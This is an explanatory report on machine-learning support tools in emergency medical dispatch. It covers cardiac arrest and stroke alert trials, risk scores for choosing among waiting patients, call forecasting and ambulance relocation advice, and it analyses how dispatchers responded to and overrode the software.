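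Asking about breathing again takes far fewer resources than a full response. If the question takes 10 seconds, dispatchers would spend about five minutes on extra questions for each additional arrest among their alerts. Asking again only helps if the second answer is more accurate than the first, and a caller who mistakes gasps for breathing may well make the same mistake twice.

The same rule can guide whoever sets the alert threshold. If missing an arrest is 99 times as bad as a needless response, the system should alert at any probability above 1%. Copenhagen's project leaders favoured sensitivity because they considered a missed arrest much worse than a false alert, but Zicari and colleagues found no justification for the balance the leaders chose. The threshold is adjustable in principle. In *Machine learning can support dispatchers*, for example, Byrsell, Claesson and Ringh (2021) tested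 a cardiac arrest model at several false-positive rates.

Using the rule this way requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the calls given a 5% probability are arrests. Developers seldom check this. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that had developed a model for emergency calls or dispatch, and none had assessed calibration.

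### Why the alerts made so little difference

One reason is that call-takers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect use of the alerts could have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points. Yet the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, based on the gap between the model and the call-takers in the 2014 recordings. That gap covered all arrests, including the hard ones that never trigger an alert. The trial also included 654 arrests instead of the planned 712.

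A trial of this size could easily miss a useful effect. The observed difference was 2.6 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 1.6 points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. At the upper end, the alerts would have prevented about 70% of the misses. Even if the alerts halved the misses, the trial had only about a two-in-three chance of a statistically significant result. Researchers would need about 1,700 arrests in each group to reliably detect a true difference of 2.6 points. At the rate of the Copenhagen trial, that would take around seven years.

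The timing of the alerts also limited their benefit. When call-takers could see the alert, they recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. When it was hidden, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared. If survival falls by 10% per minute, recognising an arrest 20 seconds sooner improves survival by about 3%, so the benefit from faster recognition could never have been large.

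The lateness of the alerts doesn't fully explain why call-takers saved no time. If they had accepted each alert at once, they would have been about 20 seconds faster than without alerts. Given how much the times varied, a true saving of more than about 15 seconds is unlikely. The times are better evidence of how call-takers responded to alerts than the recognition rates are. The times suggest that call-takers did not usually treat an alert as conclusive, although some may have taken it as a reason to ask more questions.

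Call-takers recognised 296 of the 318 cardiac arrests in the group with visible alerts and missed 22. At the other group's rate, they would have missed about 30, so the alerts may have helped with about eight arrests, though the difference could also be due to chance. Blomberg and colleagues' conclusion that call-takers did not comply with the alerts can't be established from the recognition rates alone, because nobody knows how many of the 296 arrests call-takers would have recognised without the alerts.

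Distrust, too little training and too many false alerts could each explain why call-takers did not act faster, but the trial can't show which ones did. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that no empirical study has investigated the reasons. Zicari and colleagues suggest that call-takers may have seen the alert as a way to expose their mistakes. They also wonder whether call-takers, who helped design the alert, made it too easy to ignore. Blomberg and colleagues say that in hindsight they should have given more training.

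False alerts probably mattered because they taught call-takers that an alert is usually wrong. On average, each call-taker saw about 40 alerts in 16 months, of which 33 were false. That is too few to wear anyone out. Call-takers had far fewer chances to learn that an alert could catch an arrest they had missed, since each handles only 10 to 20 arrests a year and recognises most of them unaided.

More detailed results could help distinguish these explanations. If call-takers were losing confidence because of false alerts, they should have responded less and less as the trial went on. If training was the problem, those who missed the sessions should have responded less than those who attended. The published results include neither comparison. The researchers also avoided comparing individual call-takers, partly to keep their cooperation.

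The same call-takers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from visible alerts which answers suggest an arrest, and then done better on calls with hidden alerts. This would make the alerts look less useful than they were. A trial that gave alerts to some centres and not others would avoid this problem, but it would need many more calls.

The trial also could not measure the harm that could result if call-takers took the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient was not in cardiac arrest. They had little reason to make that inference during the trial, because half of the alerts were hidden and the servers were unavailable for a quarter of calls. In routine use they might start doing so, even though the model missed 15% of arrests.

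### Newer systems for cardiac arrest and stroke

Copenhagen put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, shortly before the trial's results came out. The model is old by current standards. Zicari and colleagues report that no Danish language model was readily available when Corti built it in 2018, so its error rates are a poor guide to what newer technology could achieve.

Most later results for cardiac arrest still come from systems of that generation. In a later analysis of the Copenhagen system's errors, summarised by Lee and colleagues, sensitivity was 84.5% and positive predictive value was 17.1%, almost the same as in the trial. The model often missed arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally or had trouble with the language. Byrsell and colleagues' model recognised 86% of arrests, in a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds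 for call-takers.

Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, add that Byrsell's model identified 36% of 851 arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for call-takers. They also present the Copenhagen trial as validation of real-time support, which is misleading because the trial confirmed that the model was accurate on live calls but did not show that it helped call-takers.

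Strokes are harder to detect than cardiac arrests, because the signs are more varied and the patient may be awake and talking. Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching*, report that Copenhagen's call-takers detect 66.2% of strokes. Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, tested a model on recorded Danish calls. It detected 63.0% of strokes, and 24.9% of the calls it flagged were strokes. The two detection rates come from different sets of calls, so they don't show whether the model or the call-takers would do better.

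A newer Norwegian system for detecting stroke also uses the patient's medical history. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to emergency calls and used a language model, ModernBERT, to classify the transcripts. A separate model estimated the risk of stroke from hospital records and prescriptions, and the system combined the two estimates. In a test on 2,980 recorded calls to the Bergen centre, its sensitivity was 80.6% and its specificity 79.6%.

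The samples were very small, but the records seemed to help the system detect strokes that operators had overlooked. Of 14 such strokes, it detected 6 from the call alone and 9 when it also had the records. It was less useful for ruling strokes out, correctly doing so in only 9 of the 41 cases in which operators had wrongly suspected one.

The Norwegian system's positive predictive value of 54.1% is not directly comparable with Copenhagen's 17.8% for cardiac arrest, because strokes made up 23% of the test calls, many times their share of real calls. Bergen handles about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year. Over two years, its operators were the first to assess 831 of the study's stroke patients, or about 0.7% of calls. At that base rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 3% of alerts would be correct, and the system would raise an alert on a fifth of all calls. Iversen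 and colleagues had not yet tuned the threshold, and a higher one would reduce false alerts but miss more strokes.

The researchers did not compare the system with operators because they are still working out how to measure operators' performance fairly. In an earlier study, they counted only the codes operators had chosen and found that operators had recognised 63.4% of strokes. A revised method that captured more of the operators' suspicions raised the figure to 76.8%. A comparison based only on codes could therefore make a model look better than operators when it is not.

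Researchers in this area have hardly used large language models. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in emergency medical call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven were about recognizing or classifying patients' conditions, and none of those used a large language model as its main model. The review excluded conference papers and included neither of the stroke studies, so it may have missed other studies too.

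Better general-purpose speech recognition may not be enough. Lee and colleagues describe a test on simulated French emergency calls in which Whisper had a word error rate of 35.8%, compared with 16.1% for a model that researchers had trained further on such calls. Transcription errors can carry over into the risk estimate, for example if the software drops the "not" from "he's not breathing".

The review found only two randomised trials, the Copenhagen trial and a Swedish trial on prioritising waiting patients. It found no later trial in which call-takers received alerts about cardiac arrest or stroke, although some services, including Seattle's, already use AI on live medical calls.

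## Risk scores for choosing among waiting patients

The Swedish trial covered patients whom a nurse had already judged able to wait. When an ambulance becomes free and two or more of these patients still need one, the dispatcher has to decide who goes first.

The trial took place in Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions with about 500,000 people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. Both run their own medical dispatch centres, where nurses question callers and a dispatcher sends the vehicles. Dispatchers usually hold one ambulance back for the next priority 1 call, so shortages mostly affect patients at levels 2A and 2B. According to Region Västmanland's presentation about its dispatch centre, *Sjukvårdens Larmcentral* (2025), staff should reassess a 2A patient after 30 minutes and a 2B patient after an hour.

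During the trial, about a quarter of the 51,782 patients at the two centres who met its basic criteria waited more than 30 minutes for a dispatcher to send an ambulance. The trial's registration, Uppsala University Hospital's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, describes patients in this position as often elderly, with non-specific symptoms. A dispatcher might have to choose between an 84-year-old who has become weak and stopped eating and a 79-year-old with a fever and back pain, both at level 2A.

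### How well the scores predict

In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (2019), Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues trained an early version of the software on 24,608 Uppsala patients from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 13,595 from 2018. They compared it with the nurses' priority levels and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which runs from 0 to 21 and gives points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. NEWS had an advantage because somebody has to be with the patient to measure these signs.

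The table gives each method's concordance index, which is how often the method ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Outcome | Nurse's priority level | Risk score from the call | NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Intensive care or death in hospital | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

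This comparison puts the nurses at a disadvantage. They had only four levels to choose from, so many pairs of patients tied. They were also judging who needed an ambulance quickly, not who would need a hospital bed. A severe allergic reaction, for example, calls for a very fast response but often little hospital care afterwards.

When Spangler and colleagues re-sorted the 2018 patients by risk score alone, the share of lowest-priority patients who went on to need intensive care or die in hospital fell from 4.4% to 1.0%. But the share whom crews drove to hospital with lights and sirens rose from 1.7% to 6.1%. A score trained only on hospital outcomes would therefore have put more patients who urgently needed a crew's help at the back of the queue. Spangler and colleagues concluded that staff should be able to override the score when a case involves something the model doesn't capture.

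### From a nurse's notes to a marked patient

The version in the trial mostly predicts what the ambulance crew will find and do. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded the tool's development, reports on its *EMDAI* project page that poor data quality delayed the tool and that studies of how staff worked led the team to redesign it.

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, describe how it works:

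1. A nurse questions the caller with the help of a rule-based system, records the answers and adds notes.
2. When an ambulance becomes free, the dispatcher ticks the 2A and 2B patients who are competing for it and presses a "predict" button.
3. The software converts each patient's record into 2,367 variables. Of these, 1,432 represent common words and word pairs in the notes, and 861 represent particular answers to the scripted questions. The rest cover age, sex, type of call, location and time.
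4. Gradient boosting models, which add together many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, estimate the chance of four outcomes.
5. The software combines the four estimates into one risk score, using fixed weights.
6. A mark appears beside the patient with the highest score. It is red if the model's confidence is high and orange if it is low. The researchers used pilot data to set the cutoff so that about half of patients would fall into each group.
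7. The dispatcher confers with the nurses who took the calls, then sends the ambulance.

| Predicted outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The crew finds an abnormal airway, breathing, circulation or level of consciousness | 4 |
| The crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
| The crew gives treatment, such as medicine or oxygen, or alerts the hospital in advance | 1 |
| The patient enters hospital within 72 hours or dies within 30 days | 1 |

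Researchers can use the same weights afterwards to score what actually happened to each patient, on a scale from 0 to 8. A patient who was short of breath, received oxygen, travelled without sirens and stayed in hospital would score 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

The researchers chose the weights so that the risk score would behave like NEWS. These weights also determine which patients should go first, so someone who will probably need a hospital bed but is stable for now will usually rank below someone who may be struggling to breathe. Dispatchers can click on the mark for more information, but the mark doesn't show how far apart the patients' scores are.

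### The MADLAD trial

The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024, with Västmanland joining only for the last six months. Before comparing patients, dispatchers had to rule out cases where something other than medical risk should decide the choice, such as the patients' locations, a risk of hypothermia outdoors or a nurse already at the scene. When they pressed the button, the software randomly showed or hid its advice. Dispatchers who saw it were "encouraged but not required to comply", according to Uppsala University Hospital.

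The main question was whether the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, calculated from the first vital signs the crew measured. The crews didn't know whether the dispatcher had seen the advice. The models hadn't been trained to predict NEWS, which made the test fairer to the dispatchers.

| | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 660 | 585 |
| Ambulance went first to the patient with the highest NEWS | 68.3% | 62.5% |
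| Ambulance went first to the patient with the highest 0–8 outcome score (Uppsala only) | 69.6% | 63.0% |
| Ambulance went first to the tool's top patient | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |

The tool raised the main result, the share of correct choices, by 5.8 percentage points, or about one more correct choice in every 17 situations. The odds of a correct choice were 28% higher with the advice (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). The interval corresponds to anything from no improvement to an improvement of about 11 percentage points.

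Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, which is more than half because the researchers counted any choice as correct when the patients had the same NEWS. Dispatchers beat chance by only 6.8 percentage points without advice and by 12.6 with it.

The margin may be so small because dispatchers have good reasons for their choices that NEWS doesn't measure, such as pain, which adds no points. It may also be hard to tell over the phone which of two fairly stable patients is sicker. Spangler and colleagues consider both explanations and find some support for the second, because the 0–8 score covers treatment and hospital care but gave almost the same percentages.

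### How often the advice changed a decision

The software calculated scores even when it hid them, so the trial gives an estimate of how often dispatchers would have chosen the tool's top patient anyway. They chose that patient in 54.0% of situations when the advice was hidden and in 80.9% when it was shown. The first figure is not much better than chance, which would give a little under half, since the average situation involved 2.2 patients. Assuming the advice never put dispatchers off a patient they would otherwise have chosen, it changed their decision in about 27% of situations. That is nearly three-fifths of the 46% in which they would have disagreed with the tool.

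The Swedish dispatchers responded far more strongly to the advice than call-takers in Copenhagen, who acted almost the same whether or not they saw a cardiac arrest alert. This may be because the Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they needed to choose, and following it required no extra resources, since the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway.

Many of the changed decisions made no difference to accuracy or made it worse. If changing 27% of decisions raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, the net gain was about 22 correct choices per 100 changed decisions.

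### What the overrides cost

Dispatchers overrode the tool in 19.1% of the situations in which they saw its advice, or about 126 times. Spangler and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had always followed the advice, the ambulance would have gone to the patient with the highest NEWS in 72.2% of situations instead of 68.3%.

Always following the tool would change only the cases where dispatchers overrode it, so the whole loss of 3.9 points must come from those cases. Dispatchers overrode the tool in 19.1% of cases, and in those its choice was correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs (3.9 / 0.191), a loss of about 26 correct choices.

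When dispatchers overrode the tool, they did worse than chance. With two patients waiting, a coin toss would pick the tool's patient half the time and the dispatcher's patient the other half, so its accuracy would be midway between theirs. In these cases, the dispatchers were therefore about 10 percentage points below chance and the tool about 10 points above it. If chance was 55.7% here too, the tool was correct in about 66% of overridden cases and the dispatchers in about 45%. These figures are approximate because some situations involved three or more patients.

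These estimates also suggest that dispatchers were poor at spotting the tool's mistakes. They would have followed it about 83% of the time when it was correct and 77% when it was wrong. In the joint-accuracy model, a difference that small means the operator adds very little to the system.

The 20-point figure is imprecise because there were so few overrides, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 36 points. The timing of the measurements may also favour the tool. When a dispatcher overrode it, the patient it had ranked first waited longer for a crew and had more time to get worse before anyone measured the vital signs used to judge the decision. The analysis also counts an override as a mistake if the dispatcher sent help first to a patient in severe pain with normal vital signs, and doesn't separate such cases from misjudgements.

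Some of the disagreement was systematic, in that the tool prioritised patients with breathing difficulty, fever or infection, and elderly patients with general complaints, more often than dispatchers did. Breathing rate, oxygen level and temperature all count towards NEWS, so it is not surprising that the tool's choices scored well. The dispatchers might have scored better on a different measure of need.

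### The colour that made no difference

Dispatchers followed the tool's recommendation 81.7% of the time when it was marked red for high confidence and 80.3% when it was marked orange for low confidence, a difference that could easily be chance. The colours should have helped them decide when to trust the tool, because its top patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of high-confidence cases but only 67.4% of low-confidence ones.

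The researchers also estimated that if dispatchers had always followed red marks and made the same decisions as before on orange ones, accuracy would have been 71.8%, almost as high as with full compliance. Overriding orange marks therefore lowered accuracy by only about 0.4 points, while overriding red ones lowered it by 3.5. Roughly 52 of the 126 overrides were of red marks, but those caused about nine-tenths of the loss in accuracy.

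A centre that wanted to recover most of the loss could therefore leave orange marks to dispatchers' judgement and concentrate on red ones. It would first need to know why dispatchers treated the two alike. They may not have believed the confidence rating, or they may have read the colours as degrees of urgency, as they often are in emergency work. The trial tested neither explanation. Red marks were also wrong in more than a fifth of cases, so a dispatcher who had seen several wrong ones might reasonably doubt that red meant much.

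Spangler and colleagues found no evidence that dispatchers followed the tool more or less as time went on, but the trial was too small to rule out a gradual decline. The estimated odds of following the tool fell by about 2% a month (p = 0.07). Over 46 months, a decline of that size would cut the odds by more than half, for example lowering compliance from 87% to 73%.

Dispatchers' accuracy without the advice stayed about the same, so they don't seem to have learned from the tool how to choose better on their own. The tool didn't get measurably worse either, although the researchers retrained it twice, once after a monitoring committee suspected a decline and once when the second region joined.

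### Faster decisions

Dispatchers who saw the advice sent the ambulance a median of 96 seconds after comparing the patients (confidence interval 82 to 135), while those who did not see it took a median of 202 seconds (176 to 265). The researchers had not planned this analysis but added it after staff told them that speed mattered, so the result needs confirmation in another trial.

Both groups were supposed to confer with the nurses before deciding, and a suggestion on the screen may have shortened that discussion. Saving nearly two minutes is useful to a dispatcher with other calls to handle, but it is a small part of the patient's wait. The chosen patient waited a median of 29 minutes with the advice and 32 without it. The faster decisions were also more accurate on average, but dispatchers may still have checked less, which would do the most harm when the tool was wrong.

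### How firm the result is

The main result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). About 4% to 5% of the measurements needed for NEWS were missing, so the researchers filled them in ten times with plausible values and pooled the results. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that changing the random seed, the number that starts this process, can change whether the result is significant. The trial is not proof that the tool works, but a p-value of 0.053 from a different seed would not be a reason to dismiss it, because the estimate of about six points would hardly change. That estimate is also close to the five points that the researchers had predicted from pilot data.

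The researchers planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason is much less worrying than stopping because the results look good, but it reduced the trial's power to detect an effect.

The uneven group sizes are harder to explain. Before exclusions, the software had assigned 969 situations to the group with advice and 876 to the group without. A fair random draw would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The researchers suspect that some dispatchers who got no advice tried again. Repeating a comparison with the same patients gave the same assignment, but adding a patient led to a new draw. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because no ambulance had left before the next comparison of the same patients, and 200 of these had started in the group without advice.

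If dispatchers tried again mainly when they found the choice difficult, more of the hard cases would have ended up in the group with advice, making the tool look worse than it was. Other patterns could have made it look better than it was. The patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, which is some reassurance. If the dispatchers were in fact retrying, this also suggests that they wanted the advice, even though they overrode it almost a fifth of the time.

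The researchers also excluded 250 situations because a patient declined to take part after learning of the study. Lee and colleagues assessed both randomised trials of AI in emergency dispatch. They rated one at high risk of bias and found some concerns with the other.

Nobody knows whether the tool saves lives. A higher NEWS means a greater risk of getting worse, but the trial doesn't show that reaching the sicker patient first improved outcomes. Deaths would be very hard to study in this group because they are rare. In the 2019 validation, 0.7% of 2A and 2B patients died within two days. At that rate, about 19 of the trial's 2,764 patients would die within two days, which is far too few to compare.

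The results may not apply to other dispatch centres. All but 139 of the situations came from Uppsala, and nurses had assessed every patient. Spangler and colleagues think a similar tool could help more where call-takers have less training, because there would be more room for improvement. But the tool depends on what call-takers write down, and those with less training might record less of the information it needs.

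The trial also left out some of the hardest choices in the queue, including the trade-offs between medical need and distance that dispatchers described to Hill and colleagues. It did not include patients whose calls came more than 30 minutes apart. There is still no trial evidence on whether a dispatcher should follow the score when, for example, one patient has already waited 40 minutes and another, apparently sicker, called five minutes ago.

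## Forecasting where calls will come from and recommending which ambulance to send

Dispatchers in the Swedish trial had several patients and only one free ambulance. When a dispatcher instead has several free ambulances to choose from for one patient, the best choice depends partly on future calls. Sending a small town's only ambulance to a sprained ankle leaves the town without cover until that crew is free. How much this matters depends on how likely someone there is to call in the meantime.

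### From a call rate to a probability

Forecasters usually start with a rate, the number of calls they expect from an area in an hour. Suppose the rate is 0.2, or one call every five hours. To turn this into a probability, divide the hour into *n* short intervals, each with a 0.2/*n* chance of a call. The chance of no call all hour is (1 − 0.2/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−0.2) as the intervals shrink. For any expected number of calls λ, the chance of at least one is therefore:

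P(at least one call) = 1 − e^(−λ)

With an average of 0.2 calls per hour (λ = 0.2), the chance of at least one call in an hour is about 18%. Over three hours at the same rate, λ is 0.6 and the chance rises to 45%. The chance of two or more calls within one hour is 1.8%.

Statisticians call this the Poisson model. It implies that the waiting time between calls follows an exponential distribution. Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues (2019) modelled incidents in Nashville this way in *An Online Decision-Theoretic Pipeline for Responder Dispatch*. They divided the city into a grid of equal squares and predicted the time to the next incident from local conditions. Because one accident can lead to others, their model adjusts its weights as new incidents arrive, which is much quicker than retraining it from scratch.

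Real call counts vary more than the simple model implies. Fass and Ziou (2026), in *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT*, studied 2,101 days of calls from two regions of Quebec, with an average of 273 calls a day. If the rate never changed, the variance of the daily count would equal its mean. The actual variance was 5.1 times the mean. Some of this extra variation is predictable, because demand changes with the season and the day of the week, but some is not.

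Unpredictable variation in the call rate affects ambulance cover. Suppose an area averages 0.05 calls an hour on half of all days and 0.35 on the other half, and nobody can predict which days will be busy. The chance of at least one call in an hour is 17%, almost the same as if the rate were always 0.2. But a second call can come in while the area's only ambulance is out, and the chance of two or more calls in an hour is 2.5%, compared with 1.8% at the constant rate.

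SARIMAX, a standard statistical method that accounts for seasonal patterns, gave the best next-day forecasts in Quebec when only past call counts were used. Its forecasts were off by 19 calls on average, or about 6%. TimeGPT, a large model already trained on about 100 billion observations from many fields, was off by 25 calls, no better than averaging the previous seven days. Both results exclude holidays, when call volumes are higher and more erratic.

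A regional total is also much easier to forecast than the calls from one district. If 273 daily calls came evenly from 57 districts, each district would have about 0.2 calls an hour. Even if a forecast got that rate exactly right, whether a call came in the next hour would still depend largely on chance. A dispatcher who moves an ambulance because of an 18% risk of a call will usually see no call, so she can learn little about the forecast's accuracy from a few quiet shifts.

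### Where to keep idle ambulances

Software needs a measure of cover to turn call rates into advice on where ambulances should wait. In one common model, cover is the chance that at least one of the *k* ambulances that could reach an area within the target time is free. This chance is 1 − *q*ᵏ, where *q* is the share of time that an ambulance is busy. If ambulances are busy 40% of the time, cover is 60% with one ambulance in range, 84% with two and 94% with three.

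Each extra ambulance therefore adds less than the one before. If *d* is the area's demand, the *k*th ambulance adds *d*(1 − *q*)*q*ᵏ⁻¹ to the demand the service can expect to cover. Suppose 0.2 calls an hour are forecast in area A, which already has one ambulance in range, and 0.1 in area B, which has none. A spare ambulance would cover another 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 calls an hour in A or 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 in B. The software would suggest B, although B has half as many calls.

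The formula assumes that each ambulance is busy independently of the others, which is least realistic on a hectic evening when all of them are out at once. Counting the ambulances in range also takes some care, because an area can have cover without a crew at its station. The dispatcher in the ACT Emergency Services Agency's account of Canberra gives the example of a vehicle returning from hospital.

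### What the nearest ambulance leaves behind

Sending the nearest idle ambulance is a widespread strategy, according to the review *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*. In Nashville, "nearest" meant nearest in a straight line, regardless of roads and traffic. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that, according to city records, this rule could draw ambulances away from their depots and lengthen response times for later incidents nearby.

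Suppose a patient needs an ambulance but is not in immediate danger. Ambulance A is six minutes away and is the only cover for a town where 0.2 calls an hour are expected. Ambulance B is nine minutes away, in an area with other ambulances. The job will take an hour. If A goes, there is an 18% chance that somebody in the town will call while it is away, and that caller would wait, say, 20 minutes longer for help. Sending A would therefore add an average delay of 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 minutes for the town, but save the current patient three minutes. If every minute counts equally, sending B is slightly better.

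The answer changes if the current patient may be in cardiac arrest. A should then go, because three minutes would matter enormously to that patient and the possible later call would probably be less serious.

A rule that Andersson and Värbrand proposed in 2007 makes this distinction. As *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* explains, it sends the nearest ambulance to the most urgent calls. For other calls, it considers every ambulance within a set travel time and picks the one whose departure does least damage to the worst-prepared area. An area's preparedness is:

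ψ = (1/λ) × Σ γₐ / *t*ₐ

Here λ is a weight for the area's demand, *t*ₐ is the travel time of ambulance *a*, and γₐ is a weight that is larger for closer ambulances. Suppose two ambulances are 5 and 10 minutes away, with weights of 1 and 0.5. The sum is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. If the closer one leaves, the other becomes the nearest and its weight rises to 1, so the sum falls by 60% to 0.1.

Simulations suggest that planning for future calls can reduce late arrivals, but sometimes makes the average response much slower. In *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, a rule that did this in a large Dutch region reduced the share of late arrivals by 18% compared with sending the nearest ambulance, but made the average response 37% longer. A likely reason is that, under a rule built around a time limit, arriving in six minutes is no better than arriving in fourteen. The researchers do not claim that their rule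 is preferable in practice.

Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei (2017), in *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services*, compared dispatch rules with the best possible plan for a large Dutch ambulance provider. Sending the nearest vehicle produced about 2.7 times as many late arrivals as that plan, and a smarter rule produced about 1.9 times as many. The plan was calculated with every future call known in advance, so no rule using real forecasts could fully match it.

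Adjusting what dispatchers already do may be more practical. *Improving Ambulance Dispatching with Machine Learning and Simulation* used past records from another Dutch service to learn how its dispatchers chose ambulances. In simulation, adding rules for re-evaluating assignments and redispatching ambulances raised on-time arrivals for highly urgent calls by 0.77 percentage points. By the paper's calculation, the service would otherwise need seven more ambulance shifts a week to achieve the same gain.

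Few researchers have tried such advice in a working dispatch centre. *Dynamic ambulance relocation* (Becker, Kurland and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies of moving idle ambulances to temporary locations. Only two tested their models in real time, and none reported what happened to patients. Moving one ambulance can leave a gap that requires another move, and crews who wait at temporary locations may have no toilet, kitchen or place to rest.

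### The Flevoland pilot

*Ambulance Dispatch Center Pilots Proactive Relocation Policies to Enhance Effectiveness* (van Buuren, Jagtenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports the most detailed test on real dispatchers, a 12-week evaluation of relocation advice in the Dutch region of Flevoland in late 2015. The region had 14 ambulances during the day. Dispatchers had previously used a small table to place the first five and placed the rest by judgement.

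During the pilot, an arrow on the dispatcher's map showed which ambulance to move and where to send it. The software looked for a useful move whenever a crew started or finished a shift, left for an incident or became free. If the dispatcher entered the suggested move, the arrow disappeared. If she entered a different move, the software suggested another that took hers into account.

The software alternated between the coverage formula above and a method that minimised a penalty based on how quickly the closest available ambulance could reach each area. Both methods assumed that demand was proportional to the population of each postcode area, and neither used a forecast of calls by hour. The pilot therefore tested relocation advice but not detailed call forecasting.

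Dispatchers had to follow the suggestions unless they had information that the software lacked, for example that a crew's shift was about to end. They followed every suggestion in the first three weeks. Later they ignored some, but every ambulance move they made was one the software had proposed. Because they had been told to comply, this high rate is weak evidence of how much they trusted the advice.

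| Period | Urgent calls reached within 15 minutes | Urgent calls | Relocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2015 (three-week average) | 94.4% | 579 | 422 |
| Weeks 36–38 | 97.2% | 596 | 480 |
| Weeks 40–42 | 97.3% | 619 | 353 |
| Weeks 44–46 | 96.0% | 668 | 360 |
| Weeks 48–50 | 96.8% | 682 | 328 |

Across the four periods, crews arrived late for about 3.2% of urgent calls, compared with 5.6% earlier in the year. That is roughly 60 fewer late arrivals in 12 weeks. For 2015 as a whole, Flevoland met for the first time the Dutch requirement to reach 95% of urgent calls within 15 minutes.

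After the first three weeks, crews complained that they were moving too often. The researchers then required each suggested relocation to have a minimum benefit, and relocations fell below their old level. Some crews later asked whether the pilot had ended early. Van Buuren and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the last two periods to more urgent calls and fewer relocations. The increase in urgent calls is the more convincing reason, since the best period had fewer relocations than the one after it.

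Some dispatchers disliked the idea at first because they expected the software to tell them how to do their jobs. By the end they saw it as support and rated their experience as very good. They said the suggestions often matched their own thinking, and some that had seemed wrong turned out to be better than their usual approach. They also learned to work around its gaps, for example by sending another crew from the same base when the software proposed one close to the end of its shift.

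The pilot had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the advice. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large, and so is the region's long-term trend, since its on-time rate rose by only two points between 2010 and 2014. But the earlier figures cover January to August and the pilot ran from September to December, so weather and traffic may have differed. Crews were also on strike during the last three periods, and everyone knew researchers were watching the results.

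Along with the arrows, the software introduced a single map showing every available ambulance. Dispatchers had sometimes been unable to tell where an ambulance was until they looked at the map, so the map might have produced part of the benefit even without any advice.

However, urgent calls increased during the pilot, which should have made punctuality worse, so a real benefit is plausible. A centre could test for this benefit by keeping the map on every day and showing the arrows only on days chosen at random. The same design could compare the two methods, which performed about equally well in Flevoland but ran in different weeks.

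### Why dispatchers stop using the software when events get complicated

Flevoland's dispatchers had to follow the advice. Dispatchers with more choice may not use software in the situations it is supposed to help with. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) examined how ambulance dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns vehicles to emergencies. They used it less for more complex events, choosing vehicles manually instead.

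One possible explanation is that dispatchers trust the software's choice for a fall at home but not for a crash involving several vehicles. This could be algorithm aversion, or dispatchers could be right that the software performs worse on such events. The study concludes that user trust and the system's transparency are critical to making such software work.

Dispatchers may also have information that the software lacks. They usually have more of it in complex events, for example that a caller has mentioned a blocked road or that one patient is violent. In Flevoland, dispatchers had good reason to ignore some suggestions because the software did not account for shift ends or legal limits on working hours. Making software more transparent would do little about this, because it would not add the missing information.

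Usage figures are consistent with both explanations, so a service would need to look at results. It could record the recommended and chosen vehicles for every event, then compare them on the same measures. It could check whether the chosen crew arrived sooner than the recommended crew would have, given the recommended crew's position and the traffic. It could also check whether the chosen crew had the right skills and equipment, and whether the dispatcher had to send another unit later.

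Suppose the dispatcher and the software disagreed on 100 complex events. If the dispatcher's vehicle was the better choice in 65 of them and the software's in 35, she probably had useful knowledge. If the software's vehicle was better in 65, distrust would be the more likely explanation, and her decisions to reject its recommendations would have led to a worse choice more often than a better one. Dispatchers with extra knowledge should also reject mainly bad recommendations, whereas those who simply distrust the software would reject good and bad ones at similar rates.

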